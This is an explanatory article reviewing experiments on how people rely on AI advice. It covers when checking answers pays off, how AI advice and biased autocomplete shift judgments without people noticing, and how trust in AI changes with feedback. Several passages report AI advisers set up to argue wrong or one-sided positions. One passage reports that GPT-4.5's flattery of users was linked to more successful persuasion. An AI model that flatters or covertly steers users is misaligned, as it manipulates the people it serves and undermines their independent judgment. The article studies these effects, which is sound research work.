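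If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $200, or $6, so he should pay the $4 it costs. If he believes the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, he will value the check at $2.40 and skip it, which would be right if the error rate really were 2%. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 3.3%, so a small mistake about the AI's accuracy can change his decision. If the true rate is 5%, skipping the check costs him $2 on average each time, although he will usually lose nothing and occasionally lose $200.

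He can also misjudge how well the check works. If his real chance of catching an error is 30%, the check is worth only $3 at an error rate of 5%, and he would do better to save his time or find a more reliable way to check. The rule also holds only if he never rejects a right answer by mistake. If he misread the manual and bought the wrong pump in 2% of the cases where the AI was right, that would cost him another $3.80 on average, and the check would no longer be worth doing.

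The rule helps explain some of the experimental results. Participants without bonuses lost no money by being wrong, so it made financial sense to take the AI's answer and move on. Even bonuses gave people little reason to check. In Marcoccia and colleagues' paid groups, replacing a wrong answer with a right one was worth 20 cents. Someone who thought the AI had a 25% chance of being wrong, and who had a 60% chance of correcting it if it was, would gain 3 cents on average by checking. If she valued her time at $12 an hour, that would justify spending nine seconds on the check.

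Low stakes don't explain why people felt so sure, since admitting doubt on a confidence scale takes no extra effort. People who underestimate the chance that the AI is wrong will also check its answers too little when the stakes are high.

People can also defer to AI too little. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) compared the most and least accurate participants in an experiment on AI advice. Of the 63 least accurate, 46 overestimated how well they had done. This group relied on the AI less than the most accurate group did, and the researchers attribute their poor results partly to rejecting its advice. Overestimating one's own ability can therefore make people rely on AI too little, even though overconfidence in an answer borrowed from an AI leads to too much reliance.

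### From the laboratory to everyday harm

None of these experiments measured how much harm people suffer in daily life from accepting wrong answers. Estimating that harm would require knowing how often the AI is wrong on the questions people really ask, how often they act on its mistakes, what they would have done without it, and how much harm each mistake does. The experiments provide evidence mainly about how often people act on the AI's mistakes, and only for puzzles, film details and exam problems.

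The size of the problem depends most on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose someone follows 80% of the wrong answers she gets. If half the answers are wrong, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments, she follows 40 wrong answers in every 100. If 5% are wrong, she follows four, and she might have got some of those wrong without the AI too. If an ordinary user's chatbot is usually right, applying the experiments' losses directly to her would greatly exaggerate the harm.

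But people might follow a larger share of wrong answers when mistakes are rare, because they have less reason to look for them. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually right. A rare mistake about a medicine or a contract can also do far more harm than any mistake in these experiments, and a professional's mistake can harm other people.

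People at home can sleep on a decision, ask a friend or notice that a pump they bought doesn't fit, and some learn from such mistakes. Participants in the studies lacked these options or had little reason to use them. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether theirs did. On the other hand, a participant who knows she is in an experiment may be more alert to tricks than someone asking a quick question at home.

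A better test would follow people for several months. Researchers could give a randomly chosen group of them access to a chatbot, record which answers they acted on, and have specialists check those answers later. Comparing the serious mistakes made by people with and without the chatbot would show both its harm and its benefit, because the people without it would make mistakes that it could have prevented.

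## Do people notice how much AI changes their judgments?

People often don't notice when AI changes their judgments. In several experiments, AI advice changed what people thought, but most of them said afterwards that it had made no difference. Many of them may have been right, because advice can shift a group's average opinion without changing most of its members' minds. To show that people underestimate an AI's influence, researchers have to measure that influence separately and compare it with what people report.

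### The judgment nobody sees

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to lend her brother money. The chatbot advises against it, and she refuses him. To know how much the chatbot influenced her, she would need to know what she would have decided without asking it. She can only guess, because she never made that decision, and the arguments she read from the chatbot may influence her guess.

Researchers can record a participant's answer before she sees any advice, as they do when they measure the weight of advice. But she can then see how far she moved from her first answer, so the method is a poor test of what people notice in everyday life, where they seldom write down an opinion before asking a chatbot.

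Another method is to give opposite advice to two randomly chosen groups. Without the advice, the groups would have judged about the same on average, so a large gap between them must come from the advice. The researchers then ask everyone what they would have judged without it. If people can correctly discount the advice, the gap should disappear from these answers. If some of it remains, people have overlooked some of the influence:

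unnoticed share of influence = gap in reported no-advice judgments / gap in actual judgments

For example, if 70% of one group and 30% of the other approve of something after reading the advice, the gap is 40 points. If 60% and 40% say they would have approved without it, a gap of 20 points remains, and people have overlooked half of the influence. Because the method compares groups, it can't show which individuals are mistaken about themselves.

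### Contradictory moral advice

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) used this method in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers contradicted one another, and the researchers kept three that argued for the sacrifice and three that argued against it.

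Each participant read one of these answers and then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

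The advice influenced judgments in both versions, and in the bridge version it determined which side the majority took. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without it.

That figure alone doesn't show that people underestimated the advice's influence. The table gives an invented example with 100 people in each group, half of whom would have approved of the sacrifice without advice.

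| | Read advice for the sacrifice | Read advice against it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve after reading the advice | 70 | 30 |
| Say they would have judged differently without it | 20 | 20 |
| Say they would have approved without it | 50 | 50 |

Here the advice changed the minds of 20 people in each group, and they know it. The other 80% correctly say that it made no difference to them. Everyone is right about how the advice affected them, even though it created a 40-point gap between the groups.

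The real participants' estimates of how they would have judged without advice still depended on which advice they had read, for both dilemmas and both supposed advisers. In three of these four comparisons, the gap between the advice groups did not shrink at all. This is much stronger evidence than the 80% figure, because two randomly chosen groups should not differ in what they would have thought without advice.

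If the gap stayed the same, the 20% who thought they would have judged differently without the advice must have been split about evenly between those who believed it had persuaded them and those who believed it had pushed them toward the opposite judgment. But some participants may have wanted to seem consistent, in which case they noticed more influence than they admitted.

The exclusions are a more serious problem. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 (41%) who could correctly identify both their adviser and its advice at the end. They announced this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to suit the results. But people may remember advice better when they agree with it. If so, the rule would keep too many people who agreed with the advice.

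Excluding people who fail the memory check could create a gap between the groups even if the advice had no effect. Suppose half of each group approves of the sacrifice, and 50% of those who agree with their advice pass the check, compared with 30% of those who disagree. Then 40% of people pass overall. Among those who pass, 62.5% approve in the group that read advice for the sacrifice, compared with 37.5% in the other. That is a gap of 25 points, although everyone who says the advice made no difference is right. The real difference in memory may have been much smaller, or zero. Analysing all 1,851 people would avoid this problem, but it would also include people who had paid no attention to the advice.

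A follow-up in Japan partly addresses this worry. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, analysed all 1,814 people who received advice, so exclusions can't explain the result, and compared them with 111 who answered without any. In the switch dilemma, 50.5% of the unadvised group approved of the sacrifice, and advice shifted approval in the direction it favoured.

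But Ikeda found no significant effect in the bridge dilemma, where 22.5% approved without advice. Ikeda suggests that logical arguments may not change a judgment that rests on strong negative feelings. The country and the wording of the advice also differed from the earlier study. With little more than 100 people per condition, Ikeda could have missed a modest effect.

Results were mixed for other decisions too. When people chose between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year, they followed ChatGPT's advice to wait but not its advice to take the money now. When they chose between a male surgeon with 20 years' experience and a female surgeon with 30, advice to pick the man made more people pick him. Advice to pick the woman had little effect, perhaps because nearly four fifths already preferred her.

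Ikeda also asked people what they would have chosen without the advice, and counted them as influenced if their answer differed from their actual choice. By this measure, people who worry about making wrong decisions were more easily influenced, while trust in AI made no difference. But the measure depends on people noticing the influence, so someone who adopts ChatGPT's view and mistakes it for her own counts as uninfluenced.

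### Learning from a biased system

An AI can also influence people gradually, over many small judgments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition system trained on these answers exaggerated the slight bias and labelled 65% of new sets "more sad".

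Another 50 people then did the task with this AI. For each set, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the AI, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, 56.3% of their initial answers were "more sad", and by the last block of trials this had risen to 61.4%. They gave these initial answers before seeing the AI's answer for that set, so they weren't copying it but had learned to judge more as it did.

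This was not necessarily foolish. The AI was more biased than the people whose answers it had learned from, but it was also slightly more accurate, getting 66% of sets right compared with their 63%. A well-informed user might have followed it and tried to correct for its bias, but she would have had to notice the bias first.

The researchers ran a second experiment with 120 people to test whether people notice such influence. Participants watched dots on the move and estimated what percentage were going from left to right. They worked with three algorithms, for 30 trials each. One always gave the correct percentage, one gave estimates about 25 percentage points too high, and one was erratic but not consistently too high or too low. On each trial, participants made their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the algorithm before they saw its answer.

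People's own estimates rose by about 2 points with the biased algorithm, while their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 with the accurate one. Glickman and Sharot put these two changes on a common scale and found that the changes were about the same size. Yet people said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, which they did not think had influenced them any more than the erratic one.

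Perhaps people judged how much each algorithm had influenced them by how good its advice seemed, since it is easier to believe that one has learned from a reliable adviser than from a poor one. They may also have understood the question differently from the researchers. Someone who gave the accurate algorithm more weight in her final answers could truthfully say that it had influenced her responses more, even if both algorithms had changed her own estimates equally.

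The unnoticed influence was also small. An algorithm that was wrong by 25 points shifted people's estimates by 2 points, or 8% of its error. But the influence grew with exposure. When 50 other people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks of trials, their estimates shifted by about 5 points.

### Suggestions while writing

Autocomplete's influence may be harder to spot than that of a chatbot's advice, which is recognisable as advice, because autocomplete offers the next few words of a sentence the user has already begun. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others used an assistant, based on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to argue one side.

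People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The assistant that argued against social media had a similar effect in the opposite direction.

Only 10% of people noticed that the assistant was one-sided when it shared their opinion, and 30% when it didn't. About 34% of those it agreed with and 20% of those it disagreed with thought it had affected their argument. These figures again don't prove that people underestimated its influence on their opinions. For the share who approved of social media to rise from 35% to 45%, as few as 10 in every 100 people need to have changed their minds, so most of those who reported no influence could have been right.

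Better evidence comes from the end of the study, when Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they had thought of social media before they wrote the post. The assistant can't have changed those earlier opinions, but it shifted how people remembered them by 14% of a standard deviation, compared with about 20% for their current opinions. Many people therefore seem to have adjusted their memory of their old opinion to fit the new one, which would leave them with little change to notice.

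Several of the same researchers have since run two more experiments, published in *Science Advances* in 2026 and described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, those who received AI suggestions in favour of testing ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. A third group, who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, shifted less. Writing alongside the AI therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves.

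About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. They were not a random sample, because they chose to reject the suggestions, but such people would probably be harder to persuade than the rest.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used a biased assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

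### Knowing that the AI is biased

In the second autocomplete experiment, telling participants that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift in their opinions, whether they were told before they wrote or straight afterwards. Telling them should have helped if people accept an AI's slant because they don't see it.

The debriefing may have failed because people can't tell how far their opinions have moved. Someone who learns that her assistant was biased in favour of fracking knows in which direction to correct her opinion, but not by how much. If she believes the assistant never influenced her, she will see no reason to correct it at all. A warning beforehand should be more useful, since she could then examine each suggestion as it appears. But she would have to keep doing so while trying to write, and she may think rejecting the suggestions is enough to avoid being influenced.

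Warnings sometimes reduce AI's influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, tested warnings before a three-round conversation in which ChatGPT argued for economists' consensus view. Some warnings linked ChatGPT to the political party the participant opposed. The perception of bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. Warnings may work better when the AI is openly arguing a case and people have a strong motive to resist it.

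People can discover an AI's mistakes for themselves and still repeat them. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to decide whether images of tissue samples showed an invented disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the others it was the reverse. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong on one type, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light.

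In their third experiment, 98 people did the task first with the AI and then without it, and 99 did it in the opposite order.

| Order | Errors on the misleading samples, first half | Errors on the misleading samples, second half |
|---|---|---|
| With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after it was removed. They also made it on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which they had never seen while working with the AI. The bias faded more in the second experiment, where errors fell from 35% with the AI to 18% without it, still above the 5% among people who had never had the AI. These tests came straight after the work with the AI, so they don't show whether the bias lasts for days or weeks.

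Practising alone first did not protect people either. On their own, they misclassified only 7% of the misleading samples, but they then followed the AI to the wrong answer on 37% of them.

In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected mistakes in the AI's advice. Assuming that both groups noticed equally often, some of these people must still have followed the AI on other mistakes, because the 19% who noticed nothing would account for only about half of the errors made with the AI even if they had got every misleading sample wrong. It is easier for people to notice that an adviser is sometimes wrong than to notice which of their own answers came from it.

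A hiring experiment shows how much an AI can influence people's choices, but gives less evidence about whether they notice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied 528 people who chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, report that people without AI advice chose mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time. That figure was 90.4% when the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs. When the AI favoured non-white candidates, people chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time.

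Wilson and Caliskan describe this as a threat of hidden influence. The choices alone can't show that the influence was hidden, since a recruiter may follow a recommendation deliberately, especially if the candidates look equally good to her. She may well know that she followed the AI without knowing that it was sorting candidates by race. The trade publication HR Dive reports that people followed moderately biased recommendations closely, but when the AI was severely biased, their choices were slightly less biased than its recommendations. This could mean that some of them noticed when the bias became extreme.

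### Why the influence goes unnoticed

Psychologists offered explanations for this failure to notice influence long before chatbots existed. The broadest is that people can't directly observe what causes their own judgments. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was by far the most popular, but no shopper mentioned its position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices using general ideas about what is likely to influence someone, and that these ideas can be wrong.

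This fits the dots experiment well. A good algorithm seems more likely to influence people than a bad one, and people reported more influence from the good one even though both had influenced them equally. It also fits the trolley experiment, in which people who had read opposite advice gave opposite accounts of what they would have thought without it.

A second explanation is the bias blind spot, which Pronin, Lin and Ross described in 2002. People see biases in others more readily than in themselves. Davison proposed a third explanation in 1983, the third-person effect, which is the belief that persuasive messages affect other people more than oneself. Both imply that people will admit an AI's influence on others more readily than on themselves.

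Krügel and colleagues found some support for this. While 80% of their participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice, only 67% said this of the other participants, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. But the difference between 80% and 67% is modest. If a flattering view of themselves were the only reason people overlooked the advice's influence, most of them should have recognised its influence on everyone else, but two thirds did not. People seem to underestimate how much advice affects anyone, and to underestimate its effect on themselves even more.

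The bias blind spot and the third-person effect both predict the difference found in the trolley data, so those data can't distinguish between them. Neither effect explains the result with the dots, in which people misjudged how much one algorithm influenced them compared with another.

The fourth explanation is that people mistake suggested words or ideas for their own. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased autocomplete assistant, and replayed each person's session to help them remember it. The suggestions appeared when writers paused, often before they had worked out what they thought. Writers then judged whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of continuing to search for their own ideas. They did not notice the suggestions' influence, and they felt in full control because they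 could always edit the text.

In 1,291 other writing sessions, topics that the AI suggested were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. A writer who rejects a suggested sentence about cyberbullying may then write her own on the same topic, and she has good reason to remember writing it herself.

This would explain why autocomplete affected opinions more than a list of the same arguments did, and why rejecting the suggestions gave so little protection. Jakesch and colleagues add that people with no firm opinion may infer one from what they find themselves writing. If so, the opinion would feel like their own from the start. But other explanations also fit the autocomplete data. People may adjust their opinion to avoid contradicting what they have written, or the AI's arguments may come to mind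 more easily.

Borrowed words can't explain every case, because people who judged dots, faces and tissue samples had no text to mistake for their own. Only one of the four explanations, limited insight into one's own judgments, covers all these cases. It is also the least specific, since it doesn't predict when people will notice an influence. The four can also work together. A writer may lose track of where an idea came from and then rely on her belief that she isn't easily swayed.

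### Are human advisers any different?

People overlook the influence of other people too, so some of this may have little to do with AI. In the trolley experiment, advice had nearly the same effect whether people thought it came from ChatGPT or from a moral adviser. Ikeda found broadly similar effects for ChatGPT and human experts, and Cheng and colleagues found much the same with advice on imagined quarrels.

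Glickman and Sharot did find a difference. They repeated the face experiment with human partners, and also gave some participants a false label for their partner, with 50 people in each version.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed | Rise in their own "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | A person | 17% | 3.9 points |
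| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | People | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The label made people much more willing to change an answer. What they learned over time also depended on the source. The AI called 65% of sets "more sad" and the human partners only 55%, so the human partners had less bias to pass on. People also answer less consistently than a trained system, which makes any bias harder to pick up. A person with a strong, consistent bias might have biased participants just as much.

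On moral questions, an AI label may have the opposite effect. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed people reasons for moral and other choices, some written by humans and some by older OpenAI models. Participants agreed less with the reasons they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had written them. But participants guessed the source instead of seeing randomly assigned labels, so some may have disliked an argument first and then concluded that a machine wrote it. In the hardest moral dilemmas, people agreed more with the AI's reasons than with the human ones, and tended to think that the reasons they accepted came from humans.

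These comparisons measure how far people follow AI and human advice, not how well they notice its influence. In the bridge dilemma, Krügel and colleagues found that people who thought the advice came from a moral adviser allowed for some of its influence when they imagined judging without it, while those who thought it came from ChatGPT allowed for none. This difference did not appear in the switch dilemma, but if it is real, people may be more alert to a human adviser's influence than to a chatbot's.

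## How does trust in an AI change with repeated use?

Trust in an AI usually falls with repeated use if people keep learning that its answers were wrong. If they don't learn this, their trust can stay high or rise. In brief experiments without feedback, people followed an AI about as often when it had always been wrong as when it had always been right. There is less evidence on use over months or years, and most of it is people's opinions of an AI, with no check on whether those opinions were correct.

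### How an ideal learner would change her mind

Suppose a woman starts asking a chatbot for help with crosswords, and the next day's newspaper shows her whether it was right. She expects it to solve 80% of the clues. How much its first few answers should change her mind depends on how firm that expectation is. The beta-binomial model, a standard rule for learning how often something succeeds, treats the expectation as if it came from a number of answers she had already seen. This number is its weight:

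new belief = (weight × old belief + right answers) / (weight + all answers)

If a user expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time, and that expectation has a weight of ten, it is as if she had already seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. If she then sees ten answers and five are right, she should expect the chatbot to be right (8 + 5) / 20, or 65%, of the time. If she lowers her estimate by only half as much as she should, she will expect it to be right 72.5% of the time.

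The same ten answers should matter less to someone with more experience. If her expectation had a weight of 100, the ten answers should lower it only to 77%.

A wrong answer should also affect her more than a right one. If her 80% belief counts as much as ten answers, one right answer raises it to 82%, but one wrong answer lowers it to 73%. She already expected the chatbot to be right, so she learns little when it is. People who lose trust faster than they gain it are therefore not necessarily overreacting to mistakes.

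### Learning at half speed

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* compared 240 people in the United States with this ideal learner. Each person got ten questions on each of three tasks, with the same simulated AI available throughout. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the questions about planning a day trip and 90% of the picture questions. People either answered each question themselves or left it to the AI, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

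To measure how firm people's expectations were, the researchers also asked them before each task how accurate they would think the AI was after one right answer, and after one wrong answer. If someone expects 80% accuracy and replies "82%" and "73%", their expectation has the weight of about ten earlier answers, whereas replies of "84%" and "64%" imply a weight of four. The researchers could then compare each person with the ideal learner implied by that person's own forecasts.

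People changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule requires. Some forecasts made no sense, such as when people expected more of the AI after a mistake than after a success. The researchers tried several ways of handling these forecasts, and the changes stayed between 47% and 52% of what the rule requires. The strictest method kept fewer than half of the 7,200 estimates, and errors in the remaining forecasts could have made people look slower to adjust than they were.

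Trust in the AI carried over only partly from one task to the next. For every ten points higher people's trust was at the end of one task, it was three to four points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the picture questions at 85% would therefore start the next task 12 to 16 points higher than someone who finished the grammar questions at 45%.

The paper counts all of this carry-over as an error, because an ideal learner would start afresh on an unrelated task. That seems too strict, since the same AI did all three tasks, and a user who knows nothing else about it can reasonably take good work on one as weak evidence about another. Here the evidence was misleading because the AI was very good with pictures and very bad at grammar.

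Biswas and colleagues later reanalysed the data from their experiment in *The Belief Update Gate*. They found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after people saw the correct answer. When people did change an estimate, they moved it about 95% as far as the ideal learner would. The 95% figure overstates how well people learned, because it excludes every time they should have changed their estimate and didn't. Still, the average of one half does not describe a typical response. People mostly left their estimate alone and occasionally changed it by about the right amount, especially after a result that surprised them.

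Some people never changed an estimate in all 30 rounds, though they had seen results just as surprising as everyone else had. They may have changed their minds slightly without changing their estimates. On average, their estimates began and ended 29.5 points away from the AI's real accuracy on a task. Among people who changed at least one estimate, the average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1.

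### When nobody says who was right

Everyone in that experiment saw the correct answer after each question. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people don't see the correct answers. Participants first answered 30 hard questions, mostly on physics and probability, and said how sure they were. Each question had two possible answers, and people got about half of them right. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day ten. It is tempting to answer day five, but the correct answer is day nine because the starter doubles between day nine and day ten.

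Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in short text chats. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four chats, its answers were always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people sided with it on the fifth question.

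| Experiment | Last question | Feedback after each chat | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | One people were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | One people were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | The right answer they were surest of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third | The right answer they were surest of | No | 38% | – | 48% |
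| Fourth, AI adviser | One people were sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Fourth, human adviser | One people were sure about | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People relied less on an AI that had been wrong when they got feedback, but its record made no detectable difference when they didn't. The third experiment is the best evidence for this, because the researchers randomly assigned who got feedback. The difference between 38% and 48% in that experiment could easily be due to chance.

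In the third experiment, the researchers had the AI always argue for a wrong answer on the last question. Two thirds of the people who had learned that it was right four times out of four followed it, and gave up a right answer they had been about 95% sure of. Following it was still reasonable, because it had been right twice when they confidently disagreed with it, and people across the four experiments were wrong on 45% of the answers they were at least 90% sure of.

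It is harder to judge the 61% of people in the first experiment who followed an AI after seeing it fail four times in a row. If someone begins with a belief of 80% and a weight of ten, four mistakes should lower her belief to 57%, so she could still sensibly follow the AI on a question she knows nothing about. With a weight of five, her belief should fall to 44%, and she would do better to pick the other answer. Jones and colleagues did not measure how much people trusted the AI at the start, so we can't tell from their results how many were too slow to learn.

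People without feedback resisted some of the AI's mistakes. In the first four chats of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But resisting its wrong answers did not make them more sceptical of it on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

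In the third experiment, some people got a one-line hint with the AI's answer instead of a chat. They followed the AI much less often than people who chatted with it, but feedback had a similar effect. With feedback, 25% followed an AI that had always been right, compared with 6% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People can therefore learn from an AI's record without a conversation, but only if they know whether its earlier answers were right.

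### A high starting point

In the fourth experiment, people went with the AI's answer in 83% of its first disagreements, before they knew anything about its record. After it had given four right answers, they did so in 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they see evidence of mistakes.

But a starting rate of 83% leaves little room for an increase. The AI was also right more often in those first disagreements than on the last question, which biases the comparison against the AI. When the researchers compared only cases where the AI was equally likely to be right, its success rate rose from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that a good record can increase trust somewhat.

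People trusted human advisers less at first, and a good record barely changed that. They sided with the human adviser in 50% of first disagreements, and in 51% of last disagreements after the adviser had been right four times. Over all five chats, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time.

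This doesn't show that people would trust an AI more than a human expert. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they defended a right answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with about 5% of the AI's. One said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". The people they advised may have given them little credit for being right because their explanations were poor.

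The researchers did not tell people whether their adviser was human, although 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly. The results therefore reflect both what the advisers wrote and what people think of AI. In the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, only the label differed, and people followed the advice about equally whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser.

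Jones and colleagues also examined which features of the conversations were linked to successful persuasion, and flattery had the strongest link. When the AI flattered someone in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, which would raise a 70% success rate to about 85%. The researchers adjusted for how the person had opened the conversation, but they did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed willing to agree.

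Flattery can't be the main reason people followed the AI. GPT-5 was still very persuasive, though it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

### Why more use may not help

Chatbot users can spot mistakes more easily in some tasks than in others. A programmer finds out within seconds if the code doesn't run. But a job applicant who is rejected after a chatbot helped with his application can't tell whether its advice was bad or another candidate was better.

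As an illustration, suppose the woman with the crosswords starts asking her chatbot about medieval history. It is right 70% of the time. She notices half of its mistakes and assumes that all its other answers are right:

apparent accuracy = 1 − (share of answers that are wrong × share of mistakes noticed) = 1 − (0.3 × 0.5) = 85%

The chatbot will seem 85% accurate however long she uses it. After 20 answers, she will have noticed about three mistakes, and after 1,000 answers about 150, which is 15% in both cases.

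Long use makes her more certain of the wrong figure. When her expectation had a weight of ten answers, one mistake lowered it from 80% to 73%. After 1,000 answers, its weight is more than 1,000, and another mistake lowers her expectation by less than a tenth of a percentage point. She applies the ideal rule correctly, but to wrong evidence.

She could avoid the error by checking a random sample of answers and counting only those. If she checks only answers that look suspicious, she will probably find more mistakes among them than among the rest, and may end up trusting the chatbot too little.

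A better chatbot would narrow the gap between its real and apparent accuracy, but the remaining gap could still be dangerous. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time and a user notices half of its mistakes, so it seems 85% accurate to her. A new version is right 90% of the time, but its mistakes are subtler and she notices only one in five, so it seems 98% accurate. She now overestimates its accuracy by 8 points instead of 15, but its mistakes are five times as common as she thinks, rather than twice as common. Because she decides whether to check an answer by how likely it seems to be wrong, she may skip more of the checks worth making.

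### Early and late mistakes

The order of right and wrong answers does not affect an ideal learner's final estimate of an AI's accuracy. If the crossword chatbot gets five clues wrong and then five right, her estimate falls from 80% to 53% and recovers to 65%. If the right answers come first, it rises to 87% and then falls to the same 65%.

The order can still matter if she is free to stop using the tool. Suppose she quits any tool she expects to be right less than 60% of the time. If the mistakes come first, she quits and never sees the five right answers. Early mistakes can therefore do lasting damage to trust even when the user reasons perfectly.

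People give some of an AI's answers more weight than others depending on when they come. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* cites classic work by Hogarth and Einhorn showing that people can give too much weight to either the earliest or the latest evidence, and an experiment by Schreiner and colleagues in which people often gave the most weight to the latest result. Kahr and colleagues studied trust over a series of legal decisions and found that it depended partly on when the AI made its mistakes, according to de Jong's (2026) summary in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. These findings don't establish a general rule about whether early or late mistakes do more harm.

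Giving recent answers more weight can be sensible. The ideal rule above assumes that the AI's accuracy never changes, but developers often replace the model behind a chatbot. A user who judges the chatbot by last week's answers may then be better informed than one who averages over two years of answers.

People's first impressions of an AI also depend on how much they trust machines in general. In the three-task experiment, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation expected the AI to be about eight points more accurate at the start of a task. For ideal learners whose first impression counts as much as ten answers, that difference would shrink to four points after ten answers and to less than one point after 90. It would last longer among people who learn at half that speed.

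### Recovery after a mistake

An ideal learner needs several right answers to make up for one wrong one:

right answers needed = old belief / (1 − old belief)

After one wrong answer, a user who thought the AI was right 80% of the time needs four right answers to return to that estimate, and a user who thought it was right 95% of the time needs 19. The more someone trusted the AI, the longer the recovery should take, so slow recovery alone isn't evidence of a grudge.

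*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* suggests that people may keep underrating an AI after a mistake, even once it has given many correct answers, because they change their minds too slowly. The experiment did not test this directly. Slow learning also reduces the initial loss of trust, so someone who regains trust at half the ideal rate will have lost only half as much to begin with. Recovery would be unusually slow only if people reacted more strongly to mistakes than to successes, by more than the learning rule already allows.

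A reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues provides weak evidence that people are slightly less likely to change their estimate of an AI after a right answer than after a wrong one, even when both are equally surprising. But the researchers caution that people who already rated the AI very highly had little room to raise their rating.

How people respond to errors may also depend on the kind of machine. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* that managers reacted more strongly to errors in AI forecasts than to errors in traditional ones, even when both performed identically. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar aversion in people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes.

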